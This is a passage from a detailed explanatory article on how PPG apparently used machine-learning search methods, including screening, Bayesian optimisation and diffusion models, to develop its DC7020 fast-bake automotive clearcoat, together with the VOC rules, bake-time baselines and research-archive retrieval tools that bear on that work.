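Some limits work better as penalties, which lower a candidate's score without excluding it. *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* (2026), a study of mixtures for tiny frozen needles, combines penalties with fixed limits, such as a maximum of 2.5 moles per litre for glycerol and 1 mole per litre for sugars like trehalose. A formulation incurs a penalty with a weight of 0.35 if it has more active ingredients than a reference count from past data, and a penalty with a weight of 4.0 if it is too far from every recorded formulation.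 The software sets the cutoff for "too far" by measuring the distance from each recorded formulation to its nearest neighbour, taking the 90th percentile of those distances, and raising that value by a quarter.

A penalty for distance from the data makes sense because predictions get worse farther away from it. The penalty also keeps the search close to old products, which is a drawback for a company that wants something new. Connor says AI allowed PPG "to land in a space that we haven't been in", so if PPG's software has such a penalty, it can't be very strict.

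Expert knowledge can also make a search worse. *When Less is More: A Story of Failing Bayesian Optimization Due to Additional Expert Knowledge* describes one such case. In general, this can happen when experts add inputs they believe are important. Every extra input is another way in which two recipes can differ, so the same few tests provide less information about each input. When experts set bounds, the best recipe may lie just outside them. Connor acknowledges that people have biases and says AI can bring up options that even very good engineers would not have considered, but it cannot do so if those engineers have already excluded them. If many of the best candidates have a particular ingredient exactly at its limit, better recipes may lie beyond it, and the team can relax the limit and search again.

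### Random sampling and screening

The simplest way to generate candidate recipes is to draw them at random within the limits and screen them with the predictive models. An ordinary computer can score a very large number of recipes quickly, so it matters little if almost all of them are useless.

Random drawing still needs some care, because the ingredients have to add up to the whole. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixes three dyes with water. The software chooses only the volumes of the dyes, which may add up to no more than 250, and water makes up the rest. If it drew each dye's volume separately from the range 0 to 250, only one draw in six would stay within the total. For a clearcoat with ten ingredients, nine of them free to vary, the share would be

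1 ÷ 9! = 1 in 362,880.

A sensible program therefore draws only from the mixtures that do add up, which is a standard calculation.

The number of candidates the team needs depends on how rare the good ones are. If one recipe in 1,000 meets every target, 3,000 recipes chosen at random have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that does. If only one in a million does, the chance falls to 0.3 percent, and the team needs either far more candidates or a better way of choosing them.

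The more recipes the software compares, the more its best prediction tends to overstate how well the paint will perform. Suppose 1,000 recipes all need 10 minutes in the oven, and the model's predictions are off by about a minute, independently of one another. The lowest prediction will then be about 6.8 minutes. Someone looking for a 7-minute clearcoat would pick that recipe and be disappointed, because the lowest prediction is the one with the largest underestimate. Gaussian processes are less prone to this than many other models, because they pull poorly supported predictions towards the average.

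The long list and the shortlist that PPG's staff describe fit random sampling and screening best. Deng says the team shows newer chemists how AI can help them "screen different formulations". European Coatings, summarising the review by Le and colleagues, says that in coatings research generally, models screen vast numbers of candidates and the laboratory tests the most promising. But the staff's description does not rule out the other methods. A generative model can also produce thousands of recipes at once, and a Bayesian optimisation program may score thousands before recommending one.

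### Three candidates

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the targets are a bake time of at most 7 minutes and a gloss of at least 90, and that screening has left three clearcoats. For each prediction, the Gaussian process also gives a standard deviation s, which is the prediction's typical error.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the error in bake time is independent of the error in gloss, the chance of meeting both targets is

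P = Φ((7 − μ₁) / s₁) × Φ((μ₂ − 90) / s₂)

where μ₁ and s₁ are the predicted bake time and its error, μ₂ and s₂ are the same for gloss, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For candidate A this is Φ(1) × Φ(2), or 0.84 × 0.98.

| Candidate | Bake time (min) | Gloss | Chance of ≤ 7 min | Chance of gloss ≥ 90 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 ± 1 | 92 ± 1 | 84% | 98% | 82% |
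| B | 5 ± 3 | 93 ± 4 | 75% | 77% | 58% |
| C | 8 ± 0.5 | 95 ± 1 | 2% | almost 100% | 2% |

B has better predictions than A for both properties but is less likely to pass, because the model's predictions for B are much less certain. C is very unlikely to pass, but only because of the target the team chose. With a target of 8 minutes, its chance would be 50 percent. C also has the best gloss of the three, so a manager might want to hear about it before the team rejects it.

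The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for a clearcoat. A film that cures faster than the model predicts also has less time to level, so its gloss is likely to be lower than predicted. This hardly matters for A, whose chance of meeting both targets stays between 82 and 84 percent however closely the two errors are linked. B's chance ranges from 52 to 75 percent, and it is more likely to fall in the lower part of that range if faster curing reduces gloss.

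A team that only wants a product soon should test A first. If it can test two formulations, A and B together have about a 92 percent chance of producing at least one success, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. A slightly altered copy of A would be a worse second test than B, even though its own chance of success would be about 82 percent, because whatever made A fail would probably make the copy fail too.

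### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation turns this kind of judgement into a rule. It uses a predictive model that reports its own uncertainty, usually a Gaussian process, and a formula that scores how useful it would be to test each recipe next. The best-known formula is expected improvement. For a property that should be as low as possible, such as bake time, it is

EI(x) = (b − μ) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (b − μ) / s

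The symbols are as follows:

- x is the candidate recipe.
- b is the best result so far, here the shortest bake time that anyone has measured.
- μ and s are the predicted bake time for x and its typical error.
- Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, as before, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z.

The formula gives the average number of minutes by which the recipe would beat the record, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero. Uncertainty therefore raises the score. If a recipe might take anywhere from 2 to 8 minutes, the team could gain a lot by testing it and would lose little besides the cost of the test, since it can keep using the old recipe.

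If the best clearcoat so far bakes in 7 minutes, the scores are

A: 1 × 0.841 + 1 × 0.242 ≈ 1.08 minutes

B: 2 × 0.748 + 3 × 0.319 ≈ 2.45 minutes

C: −1 × 0.023 + 0.5 × 0.054 ≈ 0.004 minutes.

These scores don't account for gloss. A common fix is to multiply each score by the chance of passing the gloss target, which gives 1.06 for A and 1.90 for B. This puts B first, although A ranked first on the chance of success. B's shorter predicted bake time explains only part of its lead. If B had A's predicted bake time of 6 minutes and kept its own error of 3, it would still score 1.76 before the adjustment for gloss.

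The example makes B look slightly better than it should. A bell curve centred on 5 with an error of 3 assigns about a 5 percent chance to bake times below zero, and the formula counts those impossible results as large improvements. Modellers often avoid this by predicting the logarithm of the time.

In a large search, nearly every recipe has an expected improvement close to zero, as C does, and the software can no longer tell which direction leads to better ones. Taking the logarithm of the score helps, because 0.004 and 0.0004 are clearly different on a logarithmic scale. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* uses a formula of this type to match the colour of a target liquid. A robot checks the match by measuring how much light each mixture absorbs at three wavelengths. The software begins with 12 random mixtures and fits a separate Gaussian process for each wavelength. It then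 chooses 36 more mixtures one at a time, updating the models after every measurement.

Another popular score is the confidence bound. For bake time it is

μ − k × s

where k sets how much the search favours uncertainty, and lower is better. With k = 1, A scores 5, B scores 2 and C scores 7.5. *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* uses the mirror image, μ + k × s, for a property that should be high. Its software compares two ways of finding recipes with good scores. One draws candidates at random. The other uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of recipes, combines their differences to make new ones and retains those that score better, for up to 100 rounds. Each run delivers 20 candidates, and a further penalty discourages near-duplicates among them.

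That penalty matters more for paint than for dyes. A robot can mix and measure a dye quickly, so choosing one mixture at a time adds little delay. A clearcoat chemist has to spray panels, bake them and wait for them to cool and harden, and durability tests can take months, so it makes more sense to test a varied batch together. *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) also describes a colour-mixing robot guided by Bayesian optimisation, and presents colour as a "gateway problem" for laboratories that will one day balance performance against cost and environmental impact. Results from colour mixing are evidence that the loop works, but they give little indication of how many rounds a clearcoat would need.

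### What the model gains from a test

Suppose the team tests B after all, a single bake test is accurate to about 1 minute, and the result is 8 minutes. The Gaussian process weighs the old prediction against the new measurement according to how certain each one is:

new μ = (5 × 1² + 8 × 3²) ÷ (1² + 3²) = 7.7 minutes

The typical error for B falls from 3 minutes to about 0.95, and B is now a probable failure. The test also changes the predictions for similar recipes. Suppose candidate D was predicted at 5.5 ± 3 minutes and its covariance with B is 80 percent of the variance. Its prediction moves to about 7.7 ± 2, although no one has mixed it. The model's predictions had been too optimistic for that whole group of recipes, and testing one panel corrected most of the mistake.

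Testing A would have added much less information. The error in its prediction would have dropped from 1 minute to 0.7, and a result near 6 minutes would have barely changed the other predictions. So the team has to decide whether it needs a product now or a better model for later projects. PPG has some reason to want a better model, since it is reusing this one for a second low-VOC clearcoat.

The loop can make progress even when the predictions are poor. Imagine that the candidates' real bake times average 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, and that the team picks the 1 percent with the shortest predicted times. If the times are normally distributed, the real average for the chosen recipes is

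15 − 2.67 × 4 × r

where r is the correlation between predicted and real bake times and 2.67 is how far, in standard deviations, the top 1 percent of a bell curve lies from the middle on average. A very good model with r = 0.9 gets the average down to 5.4 minutes. A bad one with r = 0.3, which accounts for only 9 percent of the variation, still gets it down to 11.8. That is no use as a product, but it is a better place to start the next round.

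Chemists have seen much the same with water-based paints that go straight onto bare metal. They kept the ingredients and mixing order fixed, varied the amounts, and tried three machine learning strategies, all based on neural networks. One came with a commercial electronic lab notebook, and the chemists built the other two from open-source software. None of the three predicted test scores well from so little data, but the formulations they suggested still moved towards the target scores.

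According to UL Prospector, an online ingredient database that also publishes trade articles, predictions from small datasets can be reliable if the data are well defined and well documented. This is compatible with a neural network predicting poorly from a small dataset, because neural networks usually need more data. Together, these findings suggest judging a design system by the coatings it produces as well as by its prediction errors, since a company that drops a model because of a low R² might lose a useful search tool.

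### Going straight from the target to a recipe

Random sampling and Bayesian optimisation both look through many recipes and check each one with a predictive model. Researchers can also train a model in the opposite direction, so that it takes the desired properties and returns a recipe. Shizume and colleagues compared two such models, using the 11,520 radiative-cooling coatings their robot had made.

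The simpler model is an inverse neural network. It takes a spectrum, which is how strongly a coating absorbs each wavelength of light, and returns one value for each of the nine settings that the robot varied. Different recipes can produce nearly the same spectrum, but the network can return only one recipe for each spectrum.

That one answer may be wrong even if the network was trained on all the right ones. Shizume and colleagues trained their network to minimise the squared error, which pushes a network towards the average of the possible answers. Suppose a clearcoat cures in 7 minutes with either an acid catalyst or a base catalyst. The average is half a dose of each, but the acid and the base neutralise each other, so the clearcoat hardly cures.

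A diffusion model gets around this by producing a range of answers. Image generators often work this way. During training, the software takes a real recipe r, written as a list of rescaled numbers, and blurs it with random noise. In a common version,

rₜ = √aₜ × r + √(1 − aₜ) × n

where n is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, t counts the steps, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. If the rescaled amount of catalyst is 0.8, aₜ is 0.25 and the random number happens to be −1, the blurred value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 ≈ −0.47. By the last step almost nothing of the recipe remains.

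A neural network then learns to estimate the noise n from the blurred recipe, the step number and the real recipe's properties. To design a new recipe, the software starts from pure noise, gives the network the desired properties and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step until a recipe remains. Different starting noise leads to different recipes. With the two catalysts, some runs should end at the acid, others at the base, and few in between. The model built by Shizume and colleagues first uses a second network to compress the nine settings into a code. It then runs the diffusion in that code and translates the result back into volumes and speeds.

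The target for the laboratory test was a coating that absorbs all radiation at wavelengths above 6 micrometres and none below. A surface that absorbs infrared well also radiates it well, so such a coating would radiate a lot of heat. The inverse network produced one recipe, while the diffusion model produced many. The team discarded those the robot couldn't make, ranked the rest with a forward model that predicts the spectrum from the recipe, and made the ten best. They repeated this process for each training set size, from 10 to 10,000 samples.

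Shizume and colleagues scored each coating by adding its average distance from the target in visible light to its average distance in the infrared, so a perfect match would score 0 and the worst possible one 2. Models trained on more data generally led to coatings closer to the target. The improvement was less smooth than the fall in prediction error, because making and measuring real coatings adds variation. Most of the remaining mismatch was in visible light, where extra data helped little. They suspect the causes were the limits of their measuring equipment and the unevenness of the dried surfaces.

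The diffusion model's prediction errors were slightly larger than the inverse network's, but with little training data it continued to cover more of the possible recipes, while the inverse network's answers shrank into a narrow range. This variety lets a manufacturer choose between recipes that differ in cost or ease of production, although many of the ten recipes were similar. They were mostly concentrated paints with plenty of polymer and little solvent, and Shizume and colleagues warn that part of this pattern may come from the way they processed the spectra.

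None of the designed coatings beat the best of the 11,520 that the robot had already made at random. This is a demanding comparison, because making 11,520 random coatings is a thorough search and the best of so many results probably reflects some luck in measurement. Coming close with ten coatings is useful if the same data can be reused for many different targets, as a paint company's archive might be. But the experiment gives no evidence that a diffusion model can find a coating better than any in its training data, which is what a company wants when it asks for its fastest clearcoat yet.

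It might not, because a diffusion model learns what existing recipes look like and produces more of the same kind. If no clearcoat in the archive bakes in less than 20 minutes, the model has no examples to draw on when asked for one that bakes in 7. Shizume and colleagues caution against treating their model as "an unrestricted generator" outside the range they explored. Random sampling isn't tied to old recipes and can combine ingredients in ways nobody has tried, but the predictive model used to evaluate those combinations will also be less reliable for them.

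### Whether this is generative AI

News reports often describe PPG's system as generative AI, but whether that is accurate depends on the definition. In the technical sense, a generative model is trained to produce new examples. A diffusion model for recipes fits this definition, but a random sampler paired with a predictive model does not, because the sampler produces the new recipes and has not been trained.

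In everyday use, generative AI means language models and chatbots. PPG's statements mostly follow this usage and distinguish these from other tools. In *A Message from our Chairman and CEO*, the introduction to PPG's 2025 sustainability report, Knavish mentions digital twins separately from generative AI and large language models, which PPG uses to speed up development and applications in the field. In the next sentence, Knavish attributes the fast clearcoat to "these efforts", which could mean either or both. But when naming what PPG used to develop the product, Knavish says "AI and machine learning".

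Budde, in Coatings World, and Bem also write about machine learning models and digital twins when discussing formulation, and neither mentions generative AI in that context. Their sentences are almost identical, so they count as one company statement rather than two independent sources.

Chemical Processing, however, names Knowledge Navigator, PPG's generative AI tool for searching its research records, as the key tool for identifying the clearcoat's formulation. The dates make this very unlikely. The same article says PPG developed the tool in the autumn of 2025 and launched it that October, while PCI's *PPG Expands Clearcoat Lineup for Collision Repair* (2025) reported the clearcoat's US launch on 12 May. A prototype might have existed earlier, but PPG has not mentioned one. More likely, the magazine confused two tools its reporter heard about on the same visit. PPG's website adds to the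 confusion by putting the label "PPG Formulation AI" next to a description of a service for searching old reports.

Language models can propose formulations. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* describes a language-model agent that can choose the next dye mixture in place of Bayesian optimisation. PPG has not reported using such a model for the clearcoat. On present evidence, "machine learning" is the accurate term for what produced the recipe. "Generative AI" would be accurate only if PPG's software turned out to contain a trained generator.

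Such systems are only partly deterministic, although some retellings of the Journal's article call them deterministic in contrast to chatbots. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A fitted predictive model does this, returning the same bake time for the same recipe every time, whereas a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random. The search around the predictive model uses random sampling, so its results can vary between runs. Programmers can make the search repeatable by fixing the number that starts the random-number generator, as *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* does, but they can do the same with a diffusion model. Repeatability also doesn't make a prediction correct. If the model wrongly predicts 6 minutes for candidate A, it will do so on every run, and only a baked panel will reveal the error.

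## The fast-drying clearcoat PPG sold

PPG's search produced Deltron NXT DC7020 Premium Glamour Speed Clearcoat. PPG calls it its first product developed with AI and machine learning to meet full commercial specifications. That description does not rule out earlier AI-designed coatings that met only some specifications or never went on sale. PPG has not published the specifications.

PPG (2025) announced the US launch on 7 May 2025 and said the clearcoat cures in five minutes at 140°F (60°C) or in under 60 minutes at room temperature. Painters can spray it over either of two PPG basecoats (the coloured layer beneath), the waterborne Envirobase or the solventborne Deltron NXT, and PPG promises a high gloss over both. The announcement does not mention AI, though PPG's staff and executives credited it elsewhere. The omission is weak evidence against AI's role, since painters have no particular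 reason to care how a clearcoat was formulated.

### A clearcoat without Oxsol

According to Chemical Processing, PPG's engineers wanted a refinish clearcoat that dried quickly, gave a high-quality finish and contained no Oxsol, a solvent. The first two aims are hard to achieve together because fast drying usually makes the finish look somewhat worse. The third relates to air-quality rules.

Oxsol (parachlorobenzotrifluoride) is one of the two solvents that South Coast AQMD, the air regulator for the Los Angeles region, is removing from coatings. The rules had exempted Oxsol from the definition of a VOC because it has low photochemical reactivity and so adds very little to ground-level ozone, a main component of smog (South Coast AQMD, 2024).

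The exemption is worth a lot because of how the regulator calculates VOC content. The formula is in South Coast AQMD's *Rule 1151. Motor Vehicle and Mobile Equipment Non-Assembly Line Coating Operations* (2024):

VOC content = weight of VOCs ÷ (volume of paint − volume of water and exempt solvents)

Suppose a litre of clearcoat, ready to spray, consists of 0.4 litres of solids and 0.6 litres of ordinary solvent that weighs 850 grams per litre. (These figures are invented but realistic.) Its VOC content is

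0.6 × 850 ÷ 1 = 510 grams per litre.

Until November 2024, the Los Angeles limit for glossy clearcoats was 250. If the chemist replaces 0.44 litres of the ordinary solvent with Oxsol, the VOC content falls to

0.16 × 850 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 243 grams per litre.

The paint is now legal even though it contains as much solvent as before. With only ordinary solvents, the chemist would have to raise the solids to about 71 percent of the volume, which would make most resins far too thick to spray.

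Oxsol probably causes cancer. In June 2019, California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) added it to the state's list of chemicals known to cause cancer because the National Toxicology Program, a federal body, had formally identified it as a carcinogen (OEHHA, *Notice to Interested Parties*, 2019). According to Bradley's *Draft Staff Report Proposed Amended Rule 1151* (2024), OEHHA finished its own assessment in 2020 and judged Oxsol a stronger carcinogen than tert-butyl acetate, the other exempt solvent. By then, a committee of the Los Angeles regulator had told its staff to put lower toxicity ahead of lower VOC emissions. The region has about 3,000 body shops, many of them close to homes.

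The amended rule bars clearcoats with more than 0.01 percent Oxsol from 1 May 2025, six days before PPG announced DC7020. Sellers had another year to clear their stock, and body shops may use theirs until 1 July 2027. In exchange, the rule raised the VOC limit for glossy clearcoats to 520 grams per litre until 2030, when it returns to 250. The regulator expected the higher limit to add 4.8 tons of VOC emissions a day in the meantime, and accepted the extra smog to remove the two solvents quickly.

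DC7020 meets the National Rule, the federal VOC standard, which is looser than the old Los Angeles limit. South Coast AQMD says that paint makers do not use Oxsol in coatings formulated to the federal limits. Such a paint needs little exempt solvent, as an older PPG clearcoat, DC5050, shows. Its data sheet, *Premium Glamour Clearcoat P-254* (2023), gives a VOC content of 470 to 475 grams per litre of paint, or 489 to 492 when the calculation leaves out water and exempt solvents. That means water and exempt solvents make up only about 4 percent of the volume. Leaving Oxsol out of DC7020 was therefore probably much easier than leaving it out of a low-VOC clearcoat.

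DC7020 did make commercial sense. PPG's *Obsolescence Notice* (2025), sent to customers that October, announces the end of Low VOC Speed Clear and suggests DC7020 as the replacement, though not a direct equivalent. In Los Angeles, the temporary limit allows this switch if DC7020 has no more than 520 grams of VOCs per litre, but the launch announcement does not give its VOC content.

### Four "models"

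Keith Moquin, the PPG digital leader, told Chemical Processing that the AI system produced "four models" for the Deltron project and that three of them met the specifications. Elsewhere in the article, "model" means software that links formulation to performance. Software cannot meet a clearcoat's specifications, so Moquin most likely meant four candidate formulations. He may also have meant that the team fitted four predictive models and made the best recipe from each.

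If the four candidates were formulations, three passes is a good result for a target that combines speed with finish, but four is too few to estimate the software's success rate precisely. If the true rate were only 50 percent, and each candidate passed or failed independently, at least three would still pass about 31 percent of the time. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19 to 99 percent.

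How much the result means also depends on whether those four were the first recipes the chemists mixed or the best of several dozen they had already sprayed and measured. PPG has not said which. It also hasn't said how often its chemists' own candidates pass at the same stage, and without that figure nobody can tell how much the software improved the chance of passing.

With three acceptable recipes, PPG had a choice, but it has not disclosed how it made it.

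### From request to launch

According to NAM's summary of the January 2026 Journal article, PPG asked the AI for a quick-drying clearcoat "about a year ago". Read literally, that puts the request around January 2025, about four months before the launch. In that time, PPG would have had to make and test the candidates, choose one, start production, write the instructions for painters and supply its distributors.

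Durability testing is the hardest part to fit in. A car's clearcoat has to survive years of sun and rain, and paint makers commonly leave test panels outdoors in Florida for a year or more. They also speed up the damage in cabinets with xenon lamps and water sprays, but these tests can still take thousands of hours. A 3,000-hour test takes 125 days, so PPG would have needed a finished recipe at the start of January 2025 to complete one by 7 May.

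PPG has good reason to run these tests, because a clearcoat that peeled or yellowed after a few years could be expensive for the company. Its *Clearcoat Selection Guide* mentions a lifetime guarantee on its premium clearcoats, which applies if the body shop leaves at least 2 mils (about 50 micrometres) of clearcoat after buffing.

The simplest explanation is that "about a year" was imprecise. If the request came in the summer of 2024, PPG had about ten months, enough for a long cabinet test but not a full year outdoors. The recipe may also have used resins and ultraviolet absorbers that PPG had tested in other products, in which case the chemists would already have known a good deal about how it would weather. Or PPG may have launched the clearcoat based on cabinet tests, before the outdoor tests were finished. PPG has not published the date of the request, the date of the first successful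 panel or any durability results, so the four-month figure is not a reliable measure of how fast AI can develop a coating.

### Half of what?

NAM says the new clearcoat dries in half the time of an older product, which it does not name. Second-hand accounts of the work give a drop from 30 minutes to 5. Both figures can be right, because PPG already sold clearcoats with very different drying times.

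PPG's guide divides its clearcoats into four classes: express, speed, production and glamour. DC7020 has two of these, "Glamour" and "Speed", in its name. A speed clearcoat is for jobs of one to three panels. It needs 3 to 5 minutes between coats and dries in about 90 minutes without heat. A glamour clearcoat is for large jobs and the best gloss. It needs 10 to 15 minutes or more between coats and dries overnight unless the shop bakes it. It also flows for longer after spraying, so it leaves less orange peel.

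The table below compares DC7020 with older PPG products and one rival from Sherwin-Williams. The DC4000 figures come from PPG's August 2023 data sheet, *Velocity Premium Clearcoat P-241*. PPG advertised DC3000's bake time in FenderBender's *Speed-Focused Clears for High-Production Performance*. Coatings World's *PPG launches Deltron DC2000* (2011) covers DC2000, the oldest of the group. I-CAR, which trains collision repairers, describes the Sherwin-Williams product on its page *Sherwin Williams*.

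| Clearcoat | Bake time | Drying at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| PPG DC7020 Premium Glamour Speed | 5 min at 140°F | under 60 min |
| PPG DC5050 Premium Glamour | 20 or 30 min at 140°F | overnight |
| PPG DC4000 Velocity Premium | 10 or 20 min at 140°F | 4–6 hours |
| PPG DC3000 High Velocity | 9 min at a "low temperature" | not stated |
| PPG DC2000 Ultra Velocity | none | 20–25 min |
| Sherwin-Williams HPC15 | none | as little as 15 min |

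The claim that drying time halved fits DC4000 exactly with only one of its four hardeners, the one for 60 to 75°F, which needs a 10-minute bake. The other three are for warmer conditions and need 20 minutes. If DC7020 bakes in five minutes with every hardener, a detail the announcement does not include, a body shop in a Texas summer might see its bake time fall by three quarters.

DC3000 is another plausible baseline. According to PPG's October notice, the company had planned to phase out DC3000 in favor of DC7020 before deciding to keep both. PPG evidently thought the new clearcoat could be used for many of the same jobs as DC3000, which already baked in nine minutes.

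The drop from 30 minutes to 5 fits DC5050, the product with the most similar name. Its data sheet lists a 20-minute hardener, but painters are not supposed to use that hardener over the waterborne Envirobase basecoat. Shops that spray Envirobase and want a glamour finish therefore have to bake DC5050 for 30 minutes.

The fair baseline depends on how good DC7020 looks. If its finish matches that of DC5050, PPG has cut the bake time of a glamour clearcoat by five sixths, which would be impressive. If it looks more like DC3000 or DC4000, the saving is four or five minutes. The launch announcement describes the finish only as "high-gloss", which doesn't show which clearcoat it resembles, because PPG also advertises "outstanding gloss retention" for DC3000 and "a deep, rich gloss" for DC4000. Gloss and orange-peel readings from DC7020 and DC5050, sprayed side by side, would show whether their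 finishes match.

DC7020's pot life would also be informative. Faster-drying clearcoats usually have shorter pot lives: DC5050 stays usable for 4 hours after mixing, and the faster DC4000 for 1½ to 2 hours. If DC7020 lasted as long as DC5050, PPG would have found a way around this trade-off. A pot life of half an hour would suggest that much of the extra speed might come from a more reactive mix. These details belong in the technical data sheet, which the October notice links to. The launch announcement omits them and lists no ingredients, some of which would appear in the safety data sheet. The five-minute bake is PPG's own figure, and the announcement, PPG's sustainability message and the Chemical Processing article cite no independent tests, patents or sales figures.

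At room temperature, PPG's DC2000 clearcoat dries faster than DC7020. In 2011 the company said that DC2000 would dry in 20 to 25 minutes without baking, although PPG's guide recommends express products like this mainly for spot repairs or a single panel. Sherwin-Williams says HPC15 can cure in as little as 15 minutes at 75°F. These figures are only roughly comparable, because manufacturers do not all mean the same thing by "dry". At room temperature, dust stops sticking to DC4000 after 15 to 25 minutes, but the coating takes 4 to 6 hours to air dry, and an advertiser could truthfully give either figure as its drying time.

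### Fast clearcoats with no AI in the story

PPG was developing other quick clearcoats in the same period, and it credits chemistry for their speed. PPG's *Refinisher Vol67 Issue 1 2025* (2025), a magazine for body shops in Australia and New Zealand, describes one called LVC-177. At 20°C (68°F), it is dust free in 20 minutes, and the shop can start refitting parts after 60 minutes.

According to the magazine, the work began after energy prices jumped in 2022. PPG's chemists built a new resin system and changed some of the reactive groups on the resin. They also added substances that block the catalyst at first and then evaporate from the film. This gives the paint time to level before the catalyst starts to work, after which the paint cures quickly. Dow's isocyanate-free primer, described earlier, uses ethanol in a similar way.

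PPG (2026) announced another fast-drying clearcoat, D8178, in March 2026 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It bakes in five minutes at 50°C, ten degrees cooler than DC7020, or in ten minutes at 40°C. Without heat, it is dust free in 15 minutes and ready to polish in 45. PPG attributes the speed to "new drying technology". It says 21 body shops in seven countries tried the product on hundreds of repairs, which is more field evidence than it offered when it launched DC7020.

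PPG seems to have reached about the same speed with these products by conventional means at about the same time, although it may have used AI on them without saying so, and VOC rules and basecoats differ between regions. DC7020's five minutes are therefore weak evidence of what AI added. Better evidence would be a cheaper recipe, a shorter project, or a finish that PPG's chemists had failed to achieve at that speed without the software.

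### What a shorter bake is worth

For a body shop, the baseline determines how much more work the new clearcoat allows. Suppose each job takes up the spray booth for 60 minutes besides the bake, while the painter prepares the car, sprays it and waits between coats. In an eight-hour day, one booth can handle

480 ÷ (60 + b) jobs,

where b is the bake time in minutes.

| Bake time (min) | Jobs per day | Gain from switching to a 5-minute bake |
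|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.3 | 38% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 23% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 8% |
| 5 | 7.4 | – |

A shop that switches from DC5050 with a slow hardener to DC7020 gains about two jobs a day. A shop that already uses DC4000 with the fast hardener gains half a job a day from the switch, although its bake time halves. Even a clearcoat that needed no baking would raise the total only to 8 jobs a day, because most of the hour in the booth is spent on steps other than curing.

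Real gains could be smaller. According to the data sheets for DC4000 and DC5050, the bake starts when the metal reaches 140°F, and painters should allow extra time for it to warm up. If the five-minute bake is defined the same way, the car might spend 15 or 20 minutes in a hot booth. The calculation also assumes that the booth limits how many cars the shop can finish. If cars are waiting for parts or bodywork, a faster clearcoat won't help the shop finish more of them.

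Terry Coles, who owns a body shop in Brisbane, told PPG's magazine that his shop used to bake its clearcoat for 30 minutes and now bakes LVC-177 for 10 to 15. Output rose from around 50 cars a week to between 12 and 14 a day. Over a five-day week that is an increase of 20 to 40 percent, compared with the 20 to 29 percent the formula predicts. This is only a rough check, because the shop had also switched to a faster primer, and a paint company's magazine is unlikely to print complaints from customers. Still, Coles, too, describes the bake time as halved, and PPG does not claim that AI helped develop this clearcoat.

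### The second clearcoat

PPG's next AI-assisted clearcoat is a low-VOC product, for which the loss of Oxsol matters far more. PPG has not said which VOC limit it is aiming for. The obvious candidate is 250 grams per litre, the limit Los Angeles will return to for glossy clearcoats on 1 January 2030. PPG already sells a clearcoat for that stricter standard in its budget Super Value range, but it announced DC7020 only as meeting the National Rule.

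In the invented example above, meeting that limit without any exempt solvent meant raising the solids from 40 to 71 percent of the volume. Acetone is still exempt and could replace some of the Oxsol, with the risks to the finish described earlier. The other option is to choose resins that stay thin enough to spray with less solvent. Shorter chains help, but the coating sags more and the film is usually softer until it has cured further.

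The choice of resin was central to this project. Chemical Processing reports that the model led the team to three resins and a "suggested formulation window", a range of proportions that gave the desired properties. The article does not make clear whether the three resins go into one clearcoat or are alternatives. A range is more useful to a manufacturer than a single recipe because factory batches always vary a little, and a clearcoat that works only at exact proportions would be hard to make reliably.

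The project was still underway when Chemical Processing visited in 2026, and the article gives no launch date. If DC7020 is over 250 grams per litre, as its National Rule label suggests, PPG can keep making it for Los Angeles until the temporary limit there expires at the end of 2029. Clearcoats made to that limit before 2030 may stay on sale for up to two years after it expires, and body shops may use them for up to three.

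## How PPG's chemists search old research with a language model

Knowledge Navigator, a generative AI tool that PPG launched in October 2025, can search for information about past experiments. Before putting acetone into a new clearcoat, for example, a PPG chemist would want to know whether a colleague had already tried it, perhaps fifteen years ago in another country, and what went wrong. The answer may be in a notebook that nobody has opened since.

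PPG built the tool for its science and technology group. According to Chemical Processing, it draws on electronic lab notebooks, product data sheets, formal reports and quality-management data stored in different repositories across the company. Various groups have access, with restrictions. Keith Moquin, the PPG digital leader, said the tool had grown from about 100 users a month to 500. The research centre in Allison Park has about 350 workers, so at least 150 users must work elsewhere. The growth suggests chemists find the tool useful, but it doesn't show how often its answers are right.

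Knowledge Navigator probably contains the half million reports and experiments that PPG mentions on its website, but PPG has not confirmed this. The website describes a search service meant to save researchers, scientists and engineers from checking many sources and repeating old experiments, which closely matches Knowledge Navigator's purpose. However, the page is undated and doesn't name the service or mention a language model, so it could describe an older search engine for the same archive.

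### From a question to an answer

PPG has not published Knowledge Navigator's design. Most tools of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. A public chatbot could not do this job alone because it has no access to PPG's notebooks. Ken Kisner of the software company Albert Invent said at an industry panel that tools like ChatGPT can already generate basic paint formulas, as reported in PCI's *Inside the AI Shift in Coatings* (2025). He concluded that a company's advantage lies in its internal data, though Albert Invent sells software for managing such data.

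The first step is to split every document into passages. *Benchmarking language models and agents for scientific reasoning in evolving materials laboratories* (2026) uses a collection of 28,872 scientific works split into 716,080 passages, about 25 each. At that rate, half a million reports would give more than 12 million passages. PPG's total is probably lower, because a record of one experiment is usually shorter than a published paper.

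Search results depend partly on where the software cuts the text. A notebook may record a recipe on one page and its failure on the next, and if the cut falls between them, neither passage alone shows which recipe failed. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) tests how the splitting method and the model that turns passages into numbers jointly affect searches of chemistry papers. To find scattered procedures, *RECIPER* (2026) searches structured descriptions of them as well as the original paragraphs, which improved retrieval.

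In the second step, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The software stores these vectors, and when a chemist types a question, it converts the question in the same way. It then compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, usually by cosine similarity:

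cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

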